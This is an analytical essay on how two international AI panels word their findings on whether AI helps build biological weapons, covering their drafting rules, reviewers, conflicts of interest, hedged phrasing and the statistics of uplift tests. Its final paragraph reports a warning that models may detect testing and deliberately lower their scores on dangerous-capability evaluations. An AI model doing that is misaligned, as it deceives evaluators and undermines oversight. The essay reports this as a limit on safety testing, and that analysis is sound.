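# How international scientific panels word their findings on AI and biological weapons

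## The panels and the question they face about biological weapons

Two international panels of scientists report to governments on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and both have had to consider whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build. A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin used deliberately to do harm. The older project is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The newer is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel). Neither panel has answered with a plain yes or no. In the report's February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that several developers had released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the companies "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help a novice build such a weapon.

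A minister with no scientific training who reads that sentence while deciding whether to regulate can safely conclude that some companies looked into the matter, were not reassured, and took precautions. But the sentence would be true whether a model had come close to guiding a beginner through the work or the tests were too weak to settle anything. It gives no probability and no estimate of how well the safeguards work. A minister could therefore cite it to justify either regulating or waiting. Whether this ambiguity is a fault of drafting or a fair picture of the evidence depends on who the writers were, what they had to assess, and what kept them from being more definite.

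### From Bletchley to Geneva

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments attending asked for a shared account of the science. The UK government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models.

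The UK government published an interim edition on 17 May 2024 under an earlier name, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. It covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can perform many kinds of task. The government's public summary of the main points listed disinformation, influence operations, fraud and scams as examples of malicious use. By February 2026, the writers had included the misuse of AI in biological weapons development in their short list of notable developments.

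The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field, and they began to issue shorter Key Updates between editions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* had two. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), was dated 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, by Bengio and colleagues, was dated 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

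The second full edition was published in February 2026, before a summit in India. Its writers narrowed the scope to what they call emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects such as copyright and environmental impact. They kept biological weapons, which share a section of about seven pages with chemical weapons. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their finding does not cover models released in 2026.

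The UN Panel, by contrast, grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 (Onmanorama, 2026). The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their terms last three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

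The Panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, from agriculture to child safety, and its main statement on biological weapons is one entry in a list of evidence gaps. The Panel wrote there that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. It added that the actual extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to deliberately created pandemics, "remain poorly understood".

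The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI timed its report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It promised the next annual report, on its *Preliminary Report* web page, for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

The two projects have separate origins but share several people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two more members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the UN Panel cites repeatedly. If the two agree, a government should therefore hesitate to count them as independent assessments.

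### Who reads the findings, and for what

Both panels write primarily for governments. The United Nations (2026) introduced its Panel's report as a response to governments "making consequential decisions about AI under great uncertainty", often with conflicting evidence. The findings also reach officials through national channels. For instance, the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) presents the October update on the industry department's website and names the Australian who sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, the group of government and international nominees who comment on drafts. Neither panel recommends policies, so readers have to decide for themselves what to do about the findings.

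The hardest of these decisions about biology concerns specialised AI tools for research. Bengio and colleagues report that most such tools are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it privately. Governments can restrict these tools, which would hinder some medical research, or support them and accept that a few users may misuse them. Other decisions are easier, such as requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen orders, or funding disease surveillance, better laboratory security and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs.

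How much a cautious finding matters depends on which measure a minister is considering. Disease surveillance also helps against natural outbreaks, so there is a case for it even if AI turns out to add little to the danger. Restricting a research tool hinders legitimate scientists immediately, so the minister needs to know much more than that nobody could rule out a risk.

### What counts as help

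The question "Does AI help someone build a biological weapon?" combines several questions. Such a person would have to plan the project, choose or design an agent, make it, and then use it. AI could help a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at another.

General-purpose systems mostly supply information. They gather and explain it, fit it to the user's circumstances and suggest what might have gone wrong. Developers train biological AI tools on biological data, and some of these tools can propose designs for new molecules. Developers have also begun to put chat interfaces on the specialised tools and to build AI agents that operate them, so the two kinds of system are converging. This opens the tools to people with less training, although Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much it changes the overall risk.

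Nearly all of these abilities have legitimate uses. A Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). A finding that AI is good at biology therefore does not by itself show that it can help someone make a weapon.

The UN Panel's statement covers AI assistance to non-State actors only, so it does not address countries' weapons programmes. Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel to the non-military domain, which the Panel interprets as excluding the military aspects of biological risks.

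Among private actors, the panels and their sources distinguish novices, who have no specialist training in the relevant biology, from experts. Novices lack most of what the work requires, including the judgement to notice when advice is wrong, while experts already have much of it and might mainly save time. There are far more novices than experts, so a system that made even a small fraction of them competent would increase the number of people capable of an attack. Helping experts would leave that number roughly unchanged, but could make the few dangerous ones faster or more ambitious. Bengio and colleagues report "ongoing debate" over which effect is larger.

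Much of the argument about novices concerns laboratory skill. Biologists speak of tacit knowledge, the practical expertise that people usually acquire only by doing the work themselves. Written instructions leave much of it out, so people used to be fairly confident that a beginner could not get very far with information from the internet.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and they cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The study measured how well the model diagnoses problems in laboratory work, so it does not show that a beginner could do the work with the model's advice. Some experts maintain that novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures.

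Later testing points to a similar gap between answering questions and carrying out tasks. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported in October that the UK AI Security Institute had found models stronger on biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA routinely used in laboratories, from start to finish. A warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that AI could change the biological weapons threat prompted the article. The warning is about what may be coming, so it is compatible with the institute's findings on what the tested models could do.

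### Uplift, proxy tasks and information hazards

Researchers would most like to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, such as internet access alone. In an uplift study, one group attempts the task with the AI, another attempts it with only the baseline, and the researchers compare the results.

Measuring uplift requires a baseline, such as what the same person would have found with a search engine. If a chatbot's answer adds nothing to that, the uplift is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

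Uplift is also a difference between two success rates, and it is easy to mistake it for a success rate. In an invented example, 3 in 100 beginners complete a procedure with the internet alone and 9 in 100 complete it with an AI system. The uplift is six percentage points, which can also be described as a threefold increase, but 91 of the 100 beginners using AI still fail. A reader who sees the word "substantial" in a finding about uplift needs to know which of these figures it describes.

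Researchers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a harmless proxy task instead. Bengio and colleagues give synthesising pharmaceuticals and culturing low-risk bacteria as examples. Any conclusion about weapons must then be inferred from the harmless task, and that inference may be wrong in either direction because the proxy may be easier or harder than the dangerous task.

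Earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, and the effects were generally not statistically significant. A more recent study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantially more help with proxy tasks than the internet alone. The later result is probably a better guide to current systems, because the earlier studies used weaker models, small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and Bengio and colleagues call for larger studies to confirm such results.

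Larger studies are hard to arrange, partly for legal reasons. Researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish what they find, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They may also create an information hazard, meaning information that may cause harm if shared. For example, a detailed account of where a model helped most would be useful to attackers as well as regulators.

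### Three reasons for a cautious sentence

When a panel writes that a risk "remains unclear", it often means that the panel does not know how large the risk is. Comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and most evaluations examine a single AI tool, whereas a real project might combine several. Bengio and colleagues accept that such evaluations could overstate or understate the risk. More research can reduce this kind of uncertainty, and a government can fund some of it.

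But the authors may also be cautious because they disagree. Some may be fairly confident that material barriers will stop a novice, and others that those barriers are weakening, so a vague sentence may be the only one they can all accept. The UN Panel's members affirm "broad" agreement with their report, and the Panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. A minister who mistook disagreement for ignorance would miss the reasons on each side, which may well be relevant to the decision even without new experiments.

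The remaining possibility is that the authors know more than they are allowed to publish. In that case, they are vague to protect the public or a state secret, and readers can infer little from the wording about how strong the evidence is. A minister, unlike an ordinary reader, can ask the government's own security agencies or testing institute for a private briefing.

Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes withhold results entirely because they are sensitive, and that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on the use of AI by states. The panel may therefore never have seen this information, and may sincerely write that something is unknown when a developer or an intelligence service already knows it.

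More than one of these reasons can explain the same phrase. Just after the sentence about novices, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it "remains difficult to assess" how far material barriers still constrain people who seek biological or chemical weapons. Few researchers have measured this directly, experts disagree about it, and some of the best evidence is probably secret. The minister cannot tell from the wording alone how much each of these contributed.

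## Who writes, who reviews and who has the last word

Scientists decide the wording of both AI panels' reports, including the hedged sentences that readers often assume governments negotiated. No government can delete or rewrite a sentence in either report, but governments do nominate some of the reviewers, appoint the UN Panel's members and pay for some of the work.

### From first draft to final text

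More than 30 people wrote the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio led them as Chair, with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads. Most work at universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations, and none lists a developer of leading AI models as an employer. The report lists contributors by role, not by section, so an outsider cannot tell who drafted the pages on biological weapons.

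Specialists from outside the team read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a much larger group: the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. About 70 other people reviewed informally. Bengio and colleagues do not mention a later round in which the specialists check the changes. A biologist could therefore have approved a sentence about novices in an early draft and not seen the revised version until it was published.

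Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the report, including SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also employ someone on the writing team. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it left the report with fewer independent reviewers than the long list of names suggests.

Members of the Expert Advisory Panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers considered every comment and used them where they thought appropriate. On this description, a nominee may object that the draft misreads a study or overstates a result, but not that a finding is inconvenient. This distinction is hard to enforce because an official who finds a sentence inconvenient can usually present the objection as a doubt about the evidence, and sometimes the doubt will be valid.

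Many of the nominees are officials. In July 2025, the list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page included Canada's chief science advisor, France's national coordinator for AI and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. But China had nominated a professor at its Academy of Sciences, and Japan a senior executive at Sony. Bengio and colleagues do not name the United States among the nominating countries in the 2026 edition, although their list may be incomplete. Nominees may also pass on other people's views. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described his role in the 2025 edition as a conduit to Irish AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*.

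### The published rules

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, sets out the formal rules. Under these rules, the Chair appoints the writers and makes the final decision on the report's scope and content, "including wording in the final version". The Expert Advisory Panel should meet at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding.

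If the nominees disagree about the content, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. The nominees then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Seeking consensus with government nominees on a report's content goes slightly beyond technical feedback. It is a kind of negotiation, even if one side can end it at any time. Bengio and colleagues also say that the writers "jointly" have full discretion, whereas the rules give the Chair the last word. These statements are probably compatible, since the Chair can overrule anyone else on the team but nobody outside it can overrule the team's decisions.

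It is less clear how firmly the 2024 rules apply to the 2026 edition. The UK government wrote them for the first report and called for a review before any further one. In July 2025, its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice still presented the same document for the second report, and the notice's update log records only a new list of nominees. Accounts of where the rules came from also differ. The UK government (2025) described them as agreed by the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, wrote that the UK had established them unilaterally. Both could be true if the government drafted the rules and the nominees accepted them afterwards.

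The UK is also the only government that helps staff the secretariat, which collects the nominees' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. Nine of the secretariat's 14 named staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The Security Institute also tests models, so it has its own results and reputation to consider. Nothing published suggests that its staff have misused their position, and they cannot overrule the Chair. But whoever summarises several hundred comments for the Chair has some influence over which ones get attention.

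### Forty members and no government vote

The UN Panel's members write its reports, and governments had more say in choosing them. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The selectors looked for expertise in AI and a balance of disciplines, regions and gender, and gave "due consideration" to nominations from governments. No country has more than two members.

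Governments have no further formal power over the text. The Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The Panel updates the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, but governments do not vote on the wording.

The members produced their preliminary report about three months after they first met. They met once in person, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the Panel on matters of substance. The United Nations report describes wider consultation with outside experts as a later step, and its account of the process mentions no outside review before publication.

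Far fewer people therefore wrote or reviewed the Panel's sentence on biological weapons than the equivalent passages in the International AI Safety Report. Fewer people could weaken the wording, but a mistake was also more likely to go unnoticed. The UN sorts the members' expertise into technical AI, applied AI and safety, and policy and ethics, with no category for biology or biosecurity, so a review by outside biologists would have been especially useful.

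It is unclear how the Panel's 40 members settle a disputed sentence. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work out the rules of procedure themselves. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found no explanation in the Panel's report of how the Panel decides on content when its members disagree.

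Governments argued over whether to keep more control. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 member states could change the report's language by a two-thirds majority. A single state could only add a dissenting footnote, so a government that wanted to soften a sentence on biological weapons would have needed 26 others to vote with it. The General Assembly did not set up such a council.

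### What the non-military limit removes

Governments influenced the UN Panel's biological finding far more through the mandate, which they did negotiate line by line. An explicit reference to the non-military domain first appeared in the June 2025 draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. That draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), says only that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. The General Assembly's July draft says that the Panel's own activities "are limited to" that domain.

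In its preliminary report, the Panel quotes the stricter wording and excludes chemical and biological misuse "to the extent" that it concerns the military domain.

The Panel's mandate excludes state weapons programmes, so the Panel cannot examine whether AI would help a government's laboratories to design an agent, or make a secret programme quicker or easier to hide. This exclusion matters because state programmes employ the experts with the most resources. These programmes already have trained staff, equipment and money, so how much AI helps experts matters far more to them than whether a chatbot can make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill.

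Some cases are harder to classify. An armed group might receive help from a government, or a military laboratory might do defensive research that would also be useful for attack. The phrase "to the extent" allows the Panel to cover part of such a case, but the Panel has not explained which part it would cover. A biological design tool that anyone can download raises a similar problem, because the Panel can presumably assess how it helps a terrorist but not how it helps an army.

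A minister should therefore not read the Panel's statement that the extent of the risk is poorly understood as a judgement on the whole biological threat. A defence ministry, or a delegation preparing for talks on the Biological Weapons Convention, would have to look elsewhere for the part that concerns states. The International AI Safety Report would help only a little because, although its published rules do not exclude military topics, its writers work from published sources, not classified ones.

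### How the climate panel does it

Governments negotiate wording at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Appointed scientists write a long report, based mainly on peer-reviewed research, and a shorter summary for policymakers. Governments comment on drafts of the report, and representatives of 195 member states must agree on every line of the summary before publication. The scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence in the full report.

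The UK government announced in 2024 that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the principles for its AI report. Like the IPCC, the UK emphasised comprehensiveness and objectivity, but it left out the IPCC's approval procedure.

Line-by-line approval has the benefit that a government will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence it has accepted in public. Pouget and colleagues credit the procedure with helping to bring the IPCC's findings into national and international policy. In 2024 they recommended that the UN involve governments in a similar way and leave a faster, scientist-led assessment of advanced AI to a separate body. The General Assembly instead gave the UN Panel a scientist-led process.

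Line-by-line approval would have serious drawbacks for a finding on biological weapons. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can dilute findings, particularly when scientists assign likelihoods to future events, and they note accusations that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic to reach compromise. The panels' statements on biology give no likelihoods, and line-by-line approval would probably make it harder to add them. The procedure is also slow. The IPCC usually takes five to seven years to complete an assessment, so on that schedule one that began at the Bletchley summit would appear between late 2028 and late 2030.

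### Pressure without a veto

In both AI reports, nobody can overrule the authors, so a government or company that dislikes a sentence has to persuade them to change it. The authors may still have reasons to be cautious.

Writers who know that government nominees will read a near-final draft can guess from past objections which sentences will cause trouble. They may soften those sentences in advance, writing "could" instead of "does", to avoid having more objections put on record. Pouget and colleagues report, for example, that Ireland's nominee formally noted a concern that the 2024 interim edition was too negative in tone.

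The number of reviewers probably has a similar effect. Suppose a draft reads "AI systems help novices with laboratory work." One reviewer points out that this is true only of some systems, another that the studies used proxy tasks, and a third that the company selling the model ran the main experiment. The quickest way to satisfy all three is to write "Some AI systems may help novices with some laboratory tasks." This is more accurate than the original, but the writers could have given the reader much more information by naming the systems, the tasks and the company, which would also have answered the comments.

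Neither panel may recommend policies, and this too can make a finding vaguer. The rules for the International AI Safety Report forbid recommendations, and the UN General Assembly asked its Panel for a summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A sentence such as "screening DNA orders would stop most attempts by novices" is a factual claim, but it also sounds like advice, so a careful writer may well leave it out and mention screening only as one option among several.

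Some pressures work against caution. The secretariat's duties include advising the Chair on making the report suitable for a policy audience, which should favour plain statements. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN Panel gives too much prominence to catastrophic risk, and observe that its emphases match the research agendas of some of its best-known members. If they are right, the authors' convictions may have made the report more alarming than it would have been with a different group. No public evidence shows how strongly any of these pressures affected the biological findings.

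### Companies, donors and declared interests

Several reviewers of the International AI Safety Report have a direct stake in what it says about biology. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, which bases its finding about novices on developers' pre-release tests of their models. These companies can correct mistakes about their own tests that nobody else would notice. They also care how the report describes them, although it is not obvious what they would prefer. A company may want its models to look harmless, or it may want the danger to look real so that its precautions look responsible.

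Under the 2024 rules, the report should be transparent about contributors' interests. The list of contributors gives their employers, but not their shareholdings, grants or consultancy work. For a writer at a university, these could matter more than the employer.

The UN Panel's authors include company employees. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. All members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report.

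Tucker and colleagues explain that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN Panel's members could reasonably ask for either arrangement. The critics complain that readers have neither the declarations nor an account of who checks them and what happens when a conflict is found.

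The Panel's preliminary report acknowledges funding from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor whose money comes from the technology sector. It does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions.

In September 2026, the news outlet Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it has assessed. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. That acknowledgement goes further than the UN's *FAQ*, which gives a general assurance that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the Panel's advice impartial.

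The acknowledged conflict weakens any argument that the Panel must be independent because its members represent only themselves, but it does not show that anyone altered a finding. It is hard to say which way a tie to an AI company's funders would push a sentence about biological weapons, for the same reason that the companies' own preferences are hard to guess.

The Panel's critics have connections of their own, which they disclose at the end of their article in Tech Policy Press. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network.

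### What an outsider cannot check

Under the 2024 rules, the process behind the International AI Safety Report should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality. The stages and the names of the reviewing organisations are public. But the rules don't require anyone to publish drafts, comments or the writers' replies, and the 2026 edition came out without them. Tucker and colleagues asked the UN Panel in July to publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback.

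The UN Panel has since released its first thematic brief, a short report on AI agents, as an "Advance Unedited Version". In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still complained of "structural opacity". An unedited text shows the wording before copy-editing, but not what anyone asked the writers to change. The Panel has not named biology as a subject for future briefs, although its list is not final.

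Outsiders cannot tell how a particular sentence came about without seeing the drafts. One example is the statement that companies could not exclude the possibility that their models would help a novice. An early draft may have been blunter until a company persuaded the writers to tone it down, or vaguer until a biologist insisted on stating what the tests had failed to rule out. Likewise, if an edition has no dissenting footnotes, the nominees may have agreed with it, or the writers may have already changed the text to meet their objections.

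The UN Panel's entry on biological misuse begins with "Studies show" but cites no studies. A reader who doubts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for such misuse cannot look up the evidence the Panel relied on, or find out whether AI developers produced it.

Panels have good reasons to keep some review comments private. Reviewers may be franker if they know nobody will publish their comments, and a comment on the biological pages might contain an information hazard or a company's unreleased test results. But these reasons apply to particular comments and hardly justify withholding all of them. A log with the sensitive details removed could still show how many comments on those pages came from AI companies and how often the writers accepted them.

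## Wording a finding when the evidence is thin or secret

The two AI panels assess other people's findings and run no experiments of their own, so if a researcher cannot obtain or release a result, the panels cannot write the sentence it would have supported. In the biological section of the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the main obstacles in Box 2.3: weapons treaties and security law, information hazards, classified data, and reliance on proxy tasks.

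### What the authors cannot write

The most informative uplift study would have novices try to build a real weapon instead of completing a proxy task. It could support a sentence such as "This model raised novices' success rate from 2% to 8%." No responsible researcher would run it, and even a milder version might break security laws or weapons treaties. Bengio and colleagues consider uplift studies especially exposed to this legal risk. The law also makes it hard to find out whether toxins designed by some AI tools would work. A panel can therefore report that a tool produces such designs, but not how many of them are dangerous.

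Information hazards prevent panels from publishing details such as "AI helps most at this stage, because it corrects this mistake." Bengio and colleagues instead use a diagram that marks the stages where people can use general-purpose systems or specialised biological tools. The diagram shows where AI is relevant but not how much it helps. At a marked stage, a tool might save an expert an afternoon, or it might make the stage possible for a beginner.

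Classified data mostly concerns what states are doing. Without it, the authors cannot say whether any government has used AI in a biological weapons programme. They could say that they know of no public evidence, but this would be weak reassurance because a government that had such evidence would probably classify it. On cyberattacks, the same authors state without qualification that criminals and state-associated attackers "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations". They could cite the reports that AI companies publish on the attacks they detect.

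Because researchers rely on proxy tasks, a panel can write that a model "helps novices with harmless tasks that resemble parts of making weapons", but not that it "helps novices make weapons". Bengio and colleagues keep this distinction when they describe the study that found the largest effect, writing that models gave "substantial assistance in bioweapon acquisition proxy tasks". A panel could drop the words "proxy tasks" only if somebody showed that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one, which would require the experiment that the law and ordinary caution discourage.

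One obstacle that Box 2.3 leaves out is the age of the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. One participant said that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022. This was one person's remark, not a survey of the literature, but it shows how a present-tense sentence about "AI systems" can rest on tests of systems that few people still use. A panel would need much faster testing before it could write "Today's best models give this much help."

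Commercial secrecy also limits the evidence available to a panel. According to the United Nations report, AI companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the test data that the companies choose to share. A panel can therefore rarely write "Independent testers confirmed the company's result."

### What would make each hedge false

A hedge weakens a claim, and the easiest way to see how much is to ask what would make the sentence false. In the biological section, Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They hedge mostly when they move from test results to real-world danger, and they acknowledge that the main gaps in the evidence lie in "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates".

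The most common hedges express possibility. One finding, for example, is that AI's scientific abilities "may also assist threat actors in creating biological and chemical weapons". This would be false only if no threat actor could get any help from any AI system, which nobody could show. "Can" generally describes something a researcher has seen a system do, such as troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and a test could refute that kind of claim. The change from "can" to "may" is therefore a change from observation to conjecture, which readers can easily miss in a long paragraph that contains both.

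Other hedges limit the scope of a claim. The authors write that AI systems can provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'", which would be true whether the systems provided a few kinds or nearly all of them. They make the claim more definite by citing the virology troubleshooting study, which identifies one of the kinds. They also write that developers released "(some) recent models" with heightened safeguards, but that sentence doesn't specify how many were released without them.

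Attribution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about what somebody said or did. The panel reports that OpenAI called its extra safeguards a "precautionary approach", which is true if OpenAI did so, whatever the model's abilities. Similarly, the statement that "some experts argue" that the remaining barriers are still significant for novices is true as long as a few experts argue this, even if they are mistaken.

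Attribution can be the most useful part of a sentence because it shows readers when a company has judged its own product. Readers need it in the sentence about "substantial assistance", which refers only to "a recently published real-world uplift study". They have to follow the reference number to learn that Anthropic carried out the study on its own models.

The authors also declare ignorance, writing that the effect of material barriers "remains difficult to assess". A good published measurement of how often those barriers stop people would make this false, so it is easier to check than most of the hedges around it. But a declaration of ignorance can contain an undefended claim. Bengio and colleagues write that substantial uncertainty remains about "how much AI systems increase the overall level" of risk. The words "how much" imply that AI does increase the risk. A sceptic who thinks the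 practical effect is close to zero would object to that implication, not to the uncertainty.

The UN Panel makes the equivalent assumption openly. It first says that AI is lowering the expertise needed, then says that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. This is better drafting because readers can see two claims and ask for evidence of the first.

The remaining claim is that developers "could not exclude the possibility" that their models would help novices. This would be true unless the developers had ruled that possibility out, so it would be true of a useless model that the company had barely tested. Strictly speaking, it would also be true of a model that the company knew to be dangerous.

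### What "could not exclude" means

Bengio and colleagues make this point at least five times in the 2026 edition, with varying wording. Two versions say the models might "meaningfully help" or "meaningfully assist" novices, while in the other three any assistance would count. The introduction says developers could not "confidently" rule the possibility out, which suggests that they had some grounds for ruling it out but not enough. Two versions concern biological weapons, one covers chemical weapons as well, and two refer only to weapon development.

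The word "meaningfully" changes the sentence most. Without it, the sentence would be true of practically every advanced model, because no test could show that a capable chatbot would never teach any beginner anything relevant. The word implies a level of help below which the developers would not worry, but that level is unstated, and each company sets its own.

The repeated "could" also makes the claim harder to rule out. Developers failed to exclude the possibility that the models "could assist" novices. Excluding that takes more than showing that the models did not assist the novices in a particular test, because other people might still benefit.

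A second box in the same section, Box 2.2, describes what three companies reported. The executive summary covers all three cases with a single phrase, but the companies' positions differed. OpenAI treated two systems, GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, as having reached the "High" level in its risk framework, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they had. Anthropic did not find definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find it. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk, which sounds closer to a positive result than to a failure to exclude one.

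Anthropic's position could fairly be reported under two quite different headlines, "Tests find no definitive evidence that model is dangerous" and "Company cannot rule out that model is dangerous". In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warned climate scientists that wording a finding to avoid false alarms emphasises different information from wording it to avoid missing a real effect. They also recommended considering reciprocal statements, such as giving the chance of surviving alongside the chance of dying. Bengio and colleagues give both halves in Box 2.2, but their executive summary, which a minister is more likely to read, gives only the half that guards against missing a danger.

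How much readers can learn about the risk from the phrase depends on how good the tests were. In an invented example, a developer asks *n* novices to complete a proxy task with its model, and all of them fail. Let *p* be the true success rate, meaning the share of all such novices who would succeed. If the novices work independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, the developer can exclude any value of *p* that would give this result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot exclude, called the one-sided 95% upper bound, is therefore the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

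| Novices tested, all of whom fail | Upper bound on the true success rate | Chance that all fail if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |

If the developer tests ten people and they all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. If 100 people all fail, the upper bound drops to about 3%. To exclude a rate of 1%, the developer needs 299 failures in a row. Until then, it must report that it could not exclude that rate, and the wording is the same after ten failures as after 298, even though the upper bound has fallen from 26% to just over 1%.

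The sentence would also be the same if five of the ten novices had succeeded. The main weakness of the phrase "could not exclude" is that a reader who sees only those words cannot tell a 50% success rate from a small trial in which no one succeeded. Whether the phrase applies depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the risk, and the reader knows neither.

Measuring uplift takes even more people because the researcher has to compare two groups. Suppose again that 3% of beginners complete a procedure with the internet alone and 9% complete it with an AI system. A researcher would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, the researcher would expect an average of 0.6 and 1.8 successes, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A small study that finds no significant effect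 may therefore be unable to rule out a threefold increase.

Even the large trial would give a bound only for the proxy task and for people like the volunteers, who may be less patient or less motivated than someone who really wants a weapon. The bound also assumes that the model performs normally during the test. The United Nations report warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and may lower their scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, with or without instructions to do so. If a model did this, 299 failures would be much less reassuring.

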